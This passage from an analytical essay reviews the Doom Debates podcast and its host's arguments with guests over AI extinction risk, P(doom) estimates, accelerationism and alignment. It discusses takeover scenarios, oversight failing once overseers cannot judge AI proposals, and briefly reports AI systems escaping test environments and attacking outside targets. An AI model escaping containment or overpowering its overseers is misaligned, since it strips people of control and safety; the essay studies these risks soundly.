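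The train is a useful map of the disagreement, but multiplying the probabilities at each stop can mislead, because the objections are not independent. Someone who is wrong about the pace of progress is probably wrong about the safety of the process too. If a listener is 90% sure that each of the eleven objections is wrong, treating them as independent gives only a 31% chance that all of them are wrong. Doom Debates also has an episode with 83 stops, where even 99% confidence at every stop would give just 43%. Nor is every stop an exit by itself, because solving superalignment saves people only if the ninth objection also holds and peace follows. Shapira calls the train a lattice of arguments that isn't really linear.

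### His own 50% and the Icarus curve

In a December 2023 interview, *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, Shapira put the probability of doom at 50% by 2040 and thought it might be 60% by 2060. In 2026 he told Clarke it was 50% by 2050, which is slightly more optimistic. The change is small by his standards, since he accepts any estimate from 10% to 90%.

He uses 50% mainly to show how far he is from people who think the danger is negligible. He recalled Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House, giving a figure of around 0.01% on the show, and he finds that figure indefensible. He considers the 12% he remembers from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "pretty sane". He defines doom as humanity permanently losing more than 99% of the value its future could have had, which does not require everyone to die. If superhuman AI were certain to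 arrive, he would raise his figure to about 75%, so most of his hope depends on people not building it.

When Theo Jaffee interviewed Shapira in 2023, he mentioned a joke by the physicist David Deutsch that a P(doom) is just a number someone picks between zero and one, not too close to either end. Shapira replied that people need a number to make decisions. He asked critics to start from 0.01% and keep raising it until it no longer seemed obviously too low. This is a fair argument against 0.01%, but it isn't a reason to prefer 50% to 12%, and Shapira doesn't claim that it is.

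Shapira is more cheerful about the next few years than his reputation suggests. He calls his economic forecast the Icarus curve, after the boy in Greek myth who flew higher until the sun melted his wings. He expects AI to keep making people richer and healthier until it can steer events better than they can, and then they lose control. He uses the latest models and says he would want his doctors to use them if he were in hospital.

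The curve's weakness is that good news can't count as evidence against it. If AI cures diseases and the economy booms, both Shapira and an optimist will say they expected it. They disagree only about what happens after a jump that neither has seen. Shapira says some evidence would make him less worried about the near future, such as proof that superintelligence needs data centres a thousand times larger. Ten years of little progress would also lengthen his timeline, but he would still expect doom once a true AGI arrived.

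### Robots, a fire and Logic Cop

In the studio, a fire burns behind the host, and there is a figurine of a dog pulling a lever. The dog represents Shapira and refers to a popular cartoon in which a dog sits in a burning room and says that everything is fine. Robots sing the P(doom) theme song. In a segment named "Logic Cop", Shapira has dressed as a police officer after finding a flaw in someone's reasoning. He and his team spend about twelve hours editing a typical episode.

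He does all this because, in his experience, people who know Yudkowsky's work well tend to speak in a monotone and use long words, and listeners give up on them. Shapira made the question "What's your P(Doom)?" the show's slogan, although some of his allies object that it trivializes the subject and opponents use it to make fun of doomers.

A catchy question helps because newcomers can remember it and compare guests' answers. Logic Cop is harder to defend in a show that is supposed to improve debate, because the joke works only if the audience already accepts that the host is the authority on logic and the other person is the offender.

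### Who comes on, and who doesn't

Most of Shapira's best-known guests, such as Smith, Ball, Buterin and the AI critic Gary Marcus, have had a public position to defend. He also looks for people he considers smart and underrated, often from LessWrong, the forum that grew out of the site where he first read Yudkowsky. In February and March 2026, Doom Debates released episodes with Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who thinks AI will take people's jobs but not kill them, and Daniel Holz, a physicist who helps set the Doomsday Clock. Byrnes, who largely shares Shapira's fears, also returned in that period. When one of the trainees told Shapira that he should interview more women, he agreed, saying that he had had only a couple of female guests and that the few women in the field get more requests.

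He says a conversation with an ally like Yudkowsky might be 80% interview and 20% debate. He thinks the two skills overlap, because a debater has to find out exactly what the other person believes before challenging it.

If someone won't come on the show, or hasn't been asked, Shapira can record a reaction to what that person has said or written. He did this with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He discussed it with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Both are critics of Amodei, and the episode included no one who would defend him.

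Shapira also invites guests publicly. When he sees two people arguing on X, he tells them to do it properly on his show. He and his producer make invitations that look like trading cards, with the person's photograph and the word "Invited", and ask followers to like the post. He told the trainees that about 10% of these invitations succeed and that the rate was rising, but didn't say how many he had sent. Altman and Amodei had not replied to his posts. He accuses Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of giving friendly interviews and deliberately avoiding one-on-one debates.

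Public pressure is a reasonable tactic against executives who are building something they admit could be dangerous. But their silence doesn't show that they have no answer. An executive may not want to spend two hours with a host who has announced that he will try to change their mind. The low success rate also affects what regular listeners learn, because they hear only the opponents who were willing to debate Shapira.

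### Live shows in 2026

Doom Debates had 167 episodes by early June 2026, 42 of them from that year, according to a listing for the show. Most ran from 50 minutes to just under two hours, and many of the new ones were live. Shapira held a monthly question-and-answer session in which listeners could call in and argue, and by May he was also livestreaming weekly. The live episodes were looser than the recorded debates and mixed news with callers' topics. The 29 May livestream covered top mathematicians facing irrelevance, a seven-year-old's P(doom) and whether people could switch off a dangerous AI.

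Shapira can give callers plenty of time. In one spring session, he spent about half an hour with Lee Cyrano, who argued that superintelligence won't matter for decades. In February he had debated some of Destiny's fans, who wanted their own turn on the Doom Train after Destiny had his.

### Three jobs at once

Formal debates normally have a neutral moderator, but on *Doom Debates* Shapira argues one side while also deciding which question comes next and having the final say on the edit. He also has far more practice than his guests, since he has gone through the same objections dozens of times and many of them are hearing his replies for the first time. He once candidly compared himself to a "camper" in a shooting game, a player who stays in one spot and picks off whoever comes past. The comparison doesn't suggest that he is trying to find out whether he is wrong.

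The episode titles also favour Shapira's side. The Bonnell episode and Noah Smith's return in March 2026 were both titled to highlight that the guest had become more worried, with Smith's P(doom) up tenfold. Shapira usually ends by asking whether the guest has changed his mind, and he could ask himself the same question each time.

Shapira defends his approach by saying that on a friendly podcast, guests recite their usual lines and nobody finds out whether they can support them. He believes listeners can't get a better understanding of Ball's position anywhere than on *Doom Debates*, because he tests it. He also says that a host can be confrontational and still be friendly. Much of this is convincing. He states his own view openly, publishes the long conversation as well as the teaser, and got more out of Bonnell than an interviewer who accepted "less than one percent" would have. But his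 defence only justifies asking hard questions, which a neutral moderator could also do.

Shapira sometimes changes his mind. He used to dismiss worries about unemployment, but the researcher David Duvenaud persuaded him that people could gradually lose power as they lose their economic value, even without a sudden takeover. He also has less control in live formats. At LessOnline, he let the audience vote on when to bring in the next challenger.

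## Debates with people who want AI built faster

Accelerationists are useful opponents for Shapira because many of them share his view of how powerful AI will become. A sceptic can leave the Doom Train at the first or second stop. The two accelerationists he debated on the show in May 2026 both expected machines to far exceed human ability, so he had to argue about those machines' goals and, with one guest, whether the end of biological humanity would be a loss. An earlier argument in September 2023 was mostly about the machines themselves.

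### An exception to the rule

"Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the best-known promoter of e/acc. Shapira accepted an invitation to debate Verdon, another accelerationist who goes by Bayeslord, and several others in a live audio session on X. He republished the nearly four-hour recording in *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025). In the notes, he writes that his opponents think superintelligence is unlikely to doom humanity because that would be an "illegal exception" to the rule that speeding up new technology always has the highest expected value.

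Shapira's wording makes the rule sound more rigid than Jezos has made it. In a later debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, Jezos eventually granted that some technologies might deserve a ban. That debate also weakens Shapira's taunt that Jezos has otherwise been "too chicken" to face him, since it shows that Jezos doesn't avoid every opponent who fears extinction.

A more reasonable version of the rule rests on history. People have predicted disaster from many inventions that went on to make life longer and richer, and delay harms those who would have had the benefits sooner. To judge whether superintelligence is an exception, suppose that faster development brings an extra benefit G but raises the chance of extinction by p, and that extinction would destroy a future worth V. Faster development is better only if G is greater than p × V. If it makes the future 1% better,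 an added extinction risk of just over 1% outweighs the gain. For most past inventions, p was practically zero because people survived the failures and fixed them. So although history is good evidence about G, it is poor evidence about p for superintelligence, where people might not get a second attempt.

Most of the topics in Shapira's chapter list bear on the probability of doom. The first hour was about "foom", in which an AI rapidly and repeatedly improves itself, and about when a tool becomes an agent. Bayeslord then joined, and Jezos about nine minutes after him. Later segments covered how chaos limits prediction, whether algorithms or hardware hold AI back, delays and request limits in real computer networks, and the difficulty of an off button. One segment dealt with a 5% probability of doom by GPT-5. Humanity has survived since OpenAI released that model in August 2025, but this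 is only weak evidence against a forecast with a 95% chance of survival.

Shapira titled the last half-hour "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'", and the description fits. In Doom Debates' notes for another episode, he calls himself a lifelong techno-optimist who finds it unnatural to argue against a technology. He agrees with e/acc about nearly every other invention, so more examples of useful inventions wouldn't settle the dispute. To get further, Jezos's side would have to say what evidence would show that a technology is dangerous enough to be an exception, and Shapira would have to estimate p without relying on intuitions about a machine nobody has built.

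### Ben Goertzel's case for speed

Ben Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades and in 2005 published a book that helped establish the term. He knew Yudkowsky from the futurist mailing lists of the late 1990s, where both thought that intelligence could far exceed the human level. The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sponsored some of Goertzel's early work. Yudkowsky once gave a talk at Goertzel's first AI company and told the staff to stop what they were doing.

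In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira divided the case for doom into whether a superintelligence could kill everyone and whether it would. Goertzel agreed at once that it could, and thought faulty code connected to the American military's weapons might do so without any superintelligence. He expects human-level AGI around 2029 and something significantly smarter six to twelve months later. He said it would take that long only because a sensible machine would hesitate before operating on its own brain. He thinks nobody can calculate P(doom), and jokingly gave his as "π percent".

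Goertzel's case for speed starts with the dangers that exist without AGI, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and leaders whose judgment he doesn't trust. He also expects AGI to cure diseases and ageing. In 2010 he wrote that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries amounts to "killing my grandma". Shapira responded that if other dangers gave civilisation an 80% chance of ending by 2100, AI might be a desperate gamble worth taking, but at 10% it would make sense to be careful. Goertzel said that he had no believable estimate of that chance, and that having one wouldn't change what he does.

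Shapira offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every research breakthrough, and Goertzel said he would speed things up. He expects AGI in about three years, so the dial would bring it eighteen months sooner. That would avert only a small part of the risk from other dangers. If that risk is 80% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, it comes to about 2% a year, and getting AGI eighteen months earlier would avert about 3%, even if AGI removed the other dangers immediately. If the risk is 10%, it would avert about 0.2%. Apart from the value of earlier cures, speeding up makes sense only if it adds less risk from AI itself than it averts.

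Goertzel's reason was that his own group would get to AGI first anyway. But if everyone moves twice as fast, the order of finish stays the same, so this explains why he wouldn't fear a speedup but not why he would want one. It is also doubtful that his group would be first. He doesn't aim to outraise OpenAI or Anthropic, and hopes that volunteer programmers and spare computing power on people's phones and laptops will make up the difference. He prefers the label "d/acc", for decentralised acceleration, to e/acc, and thinks some ways of speeding up AI would be bad.

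### Raising a kind machine

Goertzel would make compassion one of the AGI's main goals and then raise it like a child, by working with it on useful projects. He told Shapira that his three adult children are "pretty nice people". Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and said that engineers would have to design an equivalent for AI. His analogy gives them little help with that, because evolution has already prepared a child's brain for affection and nobody has shown how to prepare a machine in the same way.

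Goertzel and Shapira made more progress on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. Goertzel first called it "a very dishonest and misleading idea". Shapira then separated three claims: that at least one possible AI is both brilliant and immoral, that such AIs are common among all possible designs, and that people are going to build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was less sure of the second and said that only the third matters. He compared this to parenting, saying that a random child might not love him but that he didn't raise random children. Shapira agreed about the third claim, so within a few minutes they had narrowed the dispute to what engineers will do.

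Shapira and Goertzel made less progress on Shapira's objection that everyone lives "on the same game board". Shapira said computers can get faster on separate desks without hurting anyone, but as machines get better at achieving goals, one machine's success can mean someone else's failure. Goertzel found this childish, because a superintelligence wouldn't care about winning games or accumulating resources. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game in the playground, but that doesn't sum up his life. This reply is about a superintelligence's motives and doesn't address Shapira's point about its effects on others. The playground stays open only because adults who could use the land for something else leave it alone, and Goertzel's argument depends on a superintelligence leaving alone what people need.

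Goertzel expects many superintelligences to share thoughts so freely that they form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. He argues that cooperation solves more problems than conflict. When Shapira asked whether the mindplex's members would care about people, Goertzel said they would if engineers built them properly, and he later accepted that a mindplex could be malevolent. People would therefore depend on the members' values for protection, not on the network itself.

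Goertzel has tried to show mathematically that an AI's good values would last. He says he has a reasonably rigorous argument that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote itself, because it could simulate the effects of each change before making it. He has no such argument for a machine about as intelligent as a person. He also hasn't managed to convince himself that an unkind AI would become kind.

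Goertzel thinks the most dangerous period will fall between human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people will try to use the machines against one another. His proof doesn't cover the start of that period, which is the biggest weakness in his case for speed. His own experiments also give reason for caution. OmegaClaw, an agent that can rewrite its own code, sometimes disabled itself or badly misunderstood what its user wanted, so his team began testing changes on a copy first. The team had not yet added the compassionate goal system, which Goertzel expected by the end of the summer.

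Shapira saw the problem and suggested that an early, unstable AI might settle on something horrible for people. Goertzel answered that the bottleneck was describing the human world precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and complained that the money goes to chatbots and military robots instead. Shapira mostly agreed and, with time running short, moved on to Goertzel's projects, including a cryptocurrency he said had a market value of $541 million. He never asked why Goertzel wants to reach the dangerous period sooner if Goertzel can't yet prove it is safe.

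Shapira also didn't answer one of Goertzel's points. Goertzel said it would be nice if a benevolent world government decided the pace of AI, but that this wouldn't happen in the next few years. He thought the real choice was whether many groups would have human-level AGI or Trump, Xi and Putin would each control one. Shapira, who has joined PauseAI's protests, didn't argue that a treaty could offer a third option.

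### Would a superintelligence have boring goals?

Lumpenspace, known to most people by his X handle, has worked in finance and recently ran a temporary AI research lab in San Francisco. He says he is on "Team Intelligence" rather than Jezos's team. Shapira interviewed him for *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, released on 7 May 2026. The interview took place in the weeks after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, an attack both men condemned.

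Asked for his P(doom), Lumpenspace gave two figures. He put the chance that no biological humans will be left at around 30%, probably within two generations. That is more than double Buterin's 12%. He put the chance of a universe with nothing of value in it at close to zero. He is calm about the first figure because he thinks AI would supersede humans, not merely eliminate them, and would create more value than exists now.

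In terms of the earlier comparison, Lumpenspace accepts a large p but denies that losing humanity would destroy V. This disagreement is partly moral, but much of it is factual. Shapira asked him about a standard example, an AI that fills the universe with tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace said he saw little value in that, but it wouldn't happen, because any intelligence able to overcome humans would find it boring. Shapira returned to his example of a machine that can plan for any goal. He asked why it would get bored after twenty years if he told it to pursue paperclips and hadn't programmed boredom into it.

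Lumpenspace's second answer was better. He said that goals become more varied and easier to revise as intelligence grows, from ants to mice to people, so Shapira was imagining something with godlike means and "insect-like" ends. Shapira mentioned Jiro, a chef shown in a documentary devoting his life to perfect sushi. Lumpenspace couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting to be the world's best sudoku player. We can't learn much about AI from either example, because both men inherited curiosity and boredom through evolution, and a machine would not.

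Later lumpenspace weakened his claim. He accepted that a machine could have a dull goal, but said a machine that wanted more intelligence would outcompete it. Shapira replied that a machine could value intelligence purely as a tool. It might, he said, post clever guards at the edge of its territory and fill the middle with mindless copies of itself. Lumpenspace thought the machine's goals would change as it became more intelligent. He pointed out that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they use contraception.

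This is his best example, but it also helps Shapira, because it suggests that a mind can end up wanting something different from what the process that shaped it was selecting for. Shapira's case depends on the same thing happening to AI developers, who might train a system to be helpful and find that it has a different goal. The example doesn't show that the new goals would be interesting, let alone good for people. Near the end, lumpenspace added that four or five companies were advancing at about the same pace, so a machine with a dull goal might never get far enough ahead to win. Shapira said this was a new topic and they were out of time.

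Shapira and lumpenspace spent ten minutes on whether tiny robots could secretly kill everyone at once. Lumpenspace raised practical objections about energy, movement and the limited number of radio channels. Shapira conceded that killing everyone in "the same second" was tricky and suggested the same week instead. He was confident that a superintelligence would solve the engineering, though he couldn't say how, and lumpenspace reasonably objected that calling something a superintelligence doesn't remove physical limits. But neither man's conclusion depended on the robots. Lumpenspace said several times that he wasn't claiming those limits would save humanity, and Shapira thought an AI could take control using only the internet.

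### Would it be bad to be replaced?

Shapira would accept a future that belongs to digital versions of people, or to what Daniel Faggella calls "worthy successors", rather than to biological humans. But he complains that people who accept this idea in principle, such as Robin Hanson, end up approving of whatever conquers everything, even if it spreads like cancer and creates little of value.

Lumpenspace's main moral argument was that people shouldn't constrain a more complex mind merely because they can't understand it, since they would have hated their own ancestors to do the same to them. An *Australopithecus* would have found a modern city terrifying, he said, and everyone should be glad that our ancestors couldn't force their values on us. The argument is a reason not to assume that unfamiliar values must be worthless. However, it relies on people today approving of the outcome that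 produced them, and an AI that valued paperclips would presumably also be glad that nobody had stopped it.

Shapira replied that values can change without being lost. He guessed that at least 20% of all the people who have ever lived would, if given a full description of modern society, approve of it overall, even if they hated parts of it, such as gay marriage. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified. He also asked why Shapira was comparing people today with people from 5,000 years ago, when he usually compares the gap between people and superintelligence to the gap between ants and people. Shapira answered that humans, unlike rats, can wonder what the world will be like in a hundred years, and have crossed a threshold that lets them judge such things. Lumpenspace called this "an incredible coincidence".

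The 20% figure was a guess, and even if it is right, as many as 80% might disapprove. Shapira didn't say how much approval a worthy successor would need from people alive now, or which human values it would have to keep. He gave digital humans as an example of an acceptable successor and paperclips as an unacceptable one, but the difficult cases lie between them.

Lumpenspace was vague about how humans would disappear. People might gradually have fewer children or choose to become digital, or a machine might kill them. Shapira described an AI that followed its own morality and perhaps killed everyone gruesomely. He pressed lumpenspace on whether an outcome that people today would consider bad was still fine, and lumpenspace said it was. But the value of what comes afterwards doesn't settle whether the killing is wrong. Parents may hope their children will be better people than they are, but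 that doesn't give the children a right to kill them. Shapira focused on whether the successors would be worthy and hardly mentioned the people they would replace. Sherman's complaint about consent would have been useful here, because it doesn't depend on how impressive the successors are.

Neither man asked whether the successors would be conscious. Many people would see no value in a universe where nothing could feel anything, however complex its inhabitants' goals were. Lumpenspace's near-zero estimate of the chance of a worthless universe therefore depends on whether the successors would be conscious, as well as on his theory about boredom.

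### What more debate could settle

Shapira and Goertzel want much the same outcome, an AI that cares about people, so their dispute is almost entirely factual. Debating helped them find the question they disagree on, but it can't answer that question. Goertzel doesn't think theory alone will answer it either, and planned to start testing his goal system on OmegaClaw in the autumn. Lumpenspace claimed that the goals of current AIs become more varied as the AIs become more intelligent. Researchers could test that too, but Shapira didn't ask him for evidence. Such tests would teach people something about today's systems, but all three men care most about superintelligence, which might behave differently.

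No experiment can show how much a successor may differ from humanity before its rule counts as a loss, but questions can reveal what someone values, as the one about paperclips did. Shapira could have asked lumpenspace whether he would still think it fine if the machines arrived next year and killed his friends. If lumpenspace said no, he would have a moral objection to some kinds of replacement after all. If he said yes, listeners would know that better evidence about AI's goals was unlikely to make the two men agree.

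At the end, Shapira invited lumpenspace to say what might change his mind. Lumpenspace instead said that Shapira was "socially stuck" and would use anything he learned to get better at stopping AI. If that were true, Shapira would keep learning without ever revising his goal, which lumpenspace says a superintelligence can't do.

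## Debates with people who doubt the danger

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but he thinks AI is very unlikely to wipe people out. He has spent almost fifty years trying to make machines reason. He doesn't share every concern about technology. In the early 2000s, when Americans feared that India would soon write all the world's software, he chaired a study that concluded they had no need to worry. But he has warned for more than a decade that AI could take over most human work.

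In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* (March 2026), Shapira asked Vardi for his P(doom). Vardi objected that doom has no clear definition, and preferred to ask whether humanity would still exist in a thousand years. His doubts about that go well beyond AI. If the economy grew by 2.1% a year for a thousand years and the population rose to a hundred billion, he said, everyone would be a billionaire and the Earth couldn't support them. (The sum comes to about a trillion dollars each, which strengthens his point.)

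His main worry about AI is that it will leave people with nothing to do. "Suppose we succeed in automating everything," he said. "What's the purpose of humanity?" Shapira compared this to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people until they grow weak. He said he still thought AI was more likely to kill everyone "by melting our cells".

The main disagreement is over whether people would let an AI get that far out of hand. Vardi thinks they would have to be "incredible idiots" to allow it. Shapira asked how all of humanity could compete with millions of geniuses in a data centre. That is a good question, but it assumes that people have already lost control, and Vardi argues that they won't. His claim needs support too, because a company that fears its rivals may take a risk that is idiotic for humanity as a whole.

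Shapira faced a similar argument at the LessOnline conference in June, where a challenger named Federico expected warnings like Shapira's to turn researchers towards safety and slow them down. Shapira answered that "humanity is generally insane" and that anyone researching the most advanced AI today is already showing that insanity. He gave no more evidence for this than Vardi did for his faith in people's good sense.

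Vardi's signature doesn't contradict his optimism, because even a very unlikely disaster can deserve to be a global priority if it would kill everyone.

### Quintin Pope says alignment is mostly solved

Quintin Pope was a fifth-year doctoral student at Oregon State University when he debated Shapira on Twitter in October 2023. Shapira republished the recording in March 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope's main evidence was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model give more of the kinds they liked. He expected alignment to keep up as AI advanced, though he didn't claim that the 2023 version of RLHF would work unchanged on a superintelligence. He compared this to car suspensions. One from the 1960s would do badly on a modern high-performance car, he said, but engineers improved suspensions as they improved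 cars.

Shapira objected that feedback works only while the people giving it understand what they are rating. Anyone can mark down a sentence that supports Hitler. But if people have to rate a future model's proposal to put a string of DNA into an organism, they may approve it, see no harm at first and die two days later.

Pope replied that an AI gets good at something only if its training data separates good attempts from bad ones in a way that people can at least partly understand. To write moving poetry, it would need poems that people had labelled as moving, or an experiment testing which of its own poems made readers cry. He therefore doubted that a system's abilities would far exceed people's ability to give feedback.

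The example of the crying readers supports Shapira's argument more than Pope's. People can easily check whether readers cried, but not how the poem made them cry. An AI rewarded for making readers cry might learn to be cruel, which is the same problem Shapira described with his example of the cheating student.

The two men disagreed mainly about how far reasoning can take a mind beyond its training data. Shapira argued that evolution adapted beavers to build dams but never adapted anyone to fly in space, so someone who surveyed the animals a million years ago and looked only at what evolution had trained them for would not have predicted the Moon landings.

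Pope argued that most of what a beaver learns dies with it, and that a species able to pass its learning on would progress much faster than evolution. In his view, this explains humans' leap past other animals without implying that AI will make a similar one. Shapira thought people had reasoned their way into space. Pope offered Einstein as a test case, and said Einstein already knew a great deal about what physical laws look like. Shapira thought Einstein had insisted on a few constraints and worked out which theory would satisfy them. Pope later added that most valuable work needs a much smaller leap than Einstein's.

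Pope's account of the human leap is convincing because it explains why people with much the same brains made stone tools for so long before they made rockets. But it doesn't show how capable a machine could become if it started with everything people have written. Shapira also pointed to MuZero, a program that learned board games without human examples or even the rules. Pope said the millions of games it played against itself were training data, and that it was imitating its own successes. He was right about how the program learns, but a machine that can make its own data is less limited by the supply of human data than he suggested.

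Before they got to MuZero, Pope had asked whether any of this mattered for P(doom). He argued that an AI that generalised as well as Shapira fears would also generalise better from feedback about how to behave, and that its training would still determine what it used its reasoning for. This was the best point in the debate, and Shapira didn't really answer it. He asked Pope to assume a machine that could turn any goal into superhuman actions, and they went back to arguing about whether anyone would build one. To answer Pope, Shapira needed to explain why an AI's skills would extend further beyond its training than its values would.

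Shapira did better after the audience's questions. Pope had argued that an overseer needn't be as clever as the thing it oversees, because a fairly simple reward system in the human brain shapes a much cleverer one. Shapira replied that the simple system usually gets another chance to intervene, while a superintelligence might do something irreversible before its overseer gets one.

Pope admitted that it was still a mystery how far logical reasoning can reach beyond training data, but kept his P(doom) at 4%. Shapira said he had "slightly updated" because Pope had made it "a little less impossible" to imagine surviving, though his own estimate was unchanged two months later.

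### Mike Israetel expects a godlike AI to be good

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and fitness entrepreneur who also makes videos about AI and the future, accepts much more of Shapira's case than Pope does. Shapira gave about twenty minutes of their first debate, *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), to an "evil AI scenario". In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, from May 2026, Shapira says they disagree only about the outcome, because both men believe that godlike AI is coming but Israetel pictures a utopia.

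With his Icarus curve, Shapira already grants the strongest part of Israetel's case, that highly capable AI could make life wonderful. The main question is therefore what such an AI would want, since a machine able to build a utopia may not choose to build one for people. Israetel also thinks that AI is conscious, but consciousness wouldn't make it kind, since cruel people are conscious too. AI consciousness would better support lumpenspace's case, because a universe of conscious machines might have value without any people in it.

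One possible reason for optimism is that very intelligent minds become good. Shapira argued about this at length with Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, two months after the first Israetel debate. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira put the chance that intelligence produces moral goodness at 2%, and Robins at 30%. Robins pointed out that people once cared mainly about their family or tribe and later developed principles that apply to everyone. He guessed that at least 95% of the smartest people are decent, and that a mind that fully understood suffering might want to prevent it.

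Shapira asked how a moral truth could have any physical effect on a brain. He also mentioned psychopaths who are smarter than 99% of people and never reason their way out of psychopathy. He thinks psychopaths exist because a few cheats can do well in a trusting society, but too many would destroy the trust they exploit. On this view, most people are decent because they need one another, and a superintelligence might not need anyone. Robins lowered his figure to 15–20%, though he wanted to hear from a stronger defender of the idea first.

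Shapira's argument is a good reason not to assume that clever machines will be like clever people. It hardly applies to an AI whose developers deliberately train it to be kind, which brings the debate back to Pope's unanswered point.

### One guest's estimate over a year

Shapira says he never changes a guest's mind, apart from one who raised their estimate of the danger by five points. The podcaster Eneasz Brodski thinks this is normal. He told Shapira that he once argued for God in online debates, then gave up his faith over several months, and that no single conversation caused the change. If he is typical, asking guests for a new estimate at the end of an episode will miss most of a debate's effect.

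Robins, who seems to be the exception, published his reasoning both before and after the debate. In June 2025 he put a probability on each stop of the Doom Train, and together they implied a 37.5% chance of doom. He thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38% for three reasons. Earlier predictions of the end of the world had failed. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, were not very worried. AI developers and government officials, who should know more than outsiders, apparently weren't either.

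On the podcast, released in July, Shapira challenged the idea that insiders knew something reassuring. Robins then revised his adjustments and raised his estimate to 8%. His concession about morality alone would have added only about one percentage point. Three weeks earlier, a research paper from Anthropic had shifted his views more than Shapira did at any single stop, leading him to cut his estimate of the chance that AI would turn out aligned by default from 40% to 15%.

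A year later, Robins (2026) explained in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* why his estimate had risen again. He had dropped two of the three adjustments and now called his trust in insiders "incredibly politically naive". He had also lowered the weight he gave the superforecasters from 80% to 60%. Their median estimate was a 0.88% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

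If Robins had applied this new method to his old 37.5%, he would have got about 15.5%. So about twelve of the fourteen points he gained came from changing the method, and only about two from new evidence on the stops. The debate may have had a delayed effect, since Shapira had attacked one of the discarded adjustments on air and Robins thanks him at the end of the post.

Outside events also contributed. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so Robins trusted them less. Company leaders began to warn openly about the danger, and AI systems escaped their test environments and attacked outside targets. Those incidents are hard to reconcile with Pope's claim that alignment is basically solved. Yet they also led Robins to raise, from 20% to 30%, his estimate of the chance that people would catch and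 stop a rogue AI, because small accidents had got the attention of companies and politicians.

### Noah Smith's tenfold rise

Noah Smith, an economist with a widely read blog, first debated Shapira in a Doom Debates episode released in January 2026. He returned in March for *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, in which Shapira introduced Smith's new estimate as breaking news. Smith said he had earlier put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, and thought he might have given 1% for the collapse of civilisation. He now gave about 10% for either one. Collapse would leave survivors, and he said he had no useful estimate of whether they could rebuild. The tenfold rise is fair if it compares the old 1% with the new 10%, but the 10% is not Smith's estimate of a permanent disaster, which is what Shapira means by doom.

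Smith hasn't accepted Shapira's argument either. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, he had explained why he wasn't very afraid of superintelligence destroying humanity, and on the show he said he still put that risk at about the same level. But he had expected powerful systems to waver or drift from their instructions, and then he watched AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, follow orders for a long time. He now expects AI to be a "genie" before it is a god. His main scenario is an angry teenager who tells such agents to create a lethal virus.

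Smith said his P(doom) falls when AI agents stray from their instructions, because a disobedient agent might not carry out a murderer's orders and people would take small accidents as a warning. Shapira would welcome better methods of making AI obey, but they would increase the danger Smith fears most. The closest match on the Doom Train is the ninth stop, where terrorists have AIs that obey them, but Shapira treats that as a danger that remains after engineers have solved the main problem.

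The 10% figure is poorly supported. Smith told Shapira that several AI models first estimated about 1.5%, and that he "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%. He pushed in only one direction, so their final answer is weak evidence of how large the risk is. He also noticed that many forecasters in a 2023 study clustered around either zero or 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group were right. Smith wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that a recent post had a gloomier tone partly because his rabbit was sick and he was in a bad mood.

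Smith attributed his change of mind to the agents, other people's forecasts and a conversation with the economist Chad Jones, not to the earlier debate. He said Yudkowsky and Bostrom had kept his estimate low, because he had spent his time rejecting their story about machines that make paperclips and hadn't considered more realistic dangers.

Smith then told his host, "You're failing, Liron." He argued that politicians never take drastic action against something that has never happened, so anyone who wants them to slow AI down should frighten them about bioterrorism first. He said that people he talks to in Washington check that he isn't "with the Yudkowsky people". Shapira replied that some people there support Yudkowsky's organisation, including some who won't yet say so in public. Smith's rule is too strong, since governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, before anyone had stationed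 one there. But they gave up little by agreeing to that ban, and would give up far more by halting AI. Smith's advice also fits his own experience, because a danger close to things he had already seen worried him when superintelligence hadn't.

### An investor without a number

In July 2026 Shapira appeared on Milk Road AI, an investing podcast that its host, LG Doucet, calls "99% optimistic" about AI. Shapira claims to have raised Doucet's P(doom) on air, but the size of any rise is hard to judge because Doucet started without an estimate. He asked how to calculate one, and said he needed to know where he stood before asking anything else.

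Shapira (2026) first got Doucet to estimate the chance of a nuclear apocalypse by 2050. Doucet said 10%, which Shapira called "quite calibrated", although Shapira's own estimate of about 1% a year implies roughly 21% by then. Shapira then said that forecasting platforms and surveys of AI researchers put the risk of AI doom at about 15%, and that his own figure was a little higher, though he had given it as 50%. A newcomer who hears 10%, 15% and 50% before choosing a number is likely to choose one in that range. If Shapira had started with the superforecasters' 0.88%, Doucet might have given a much lower number.

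### Nine challengers in under forty minutes

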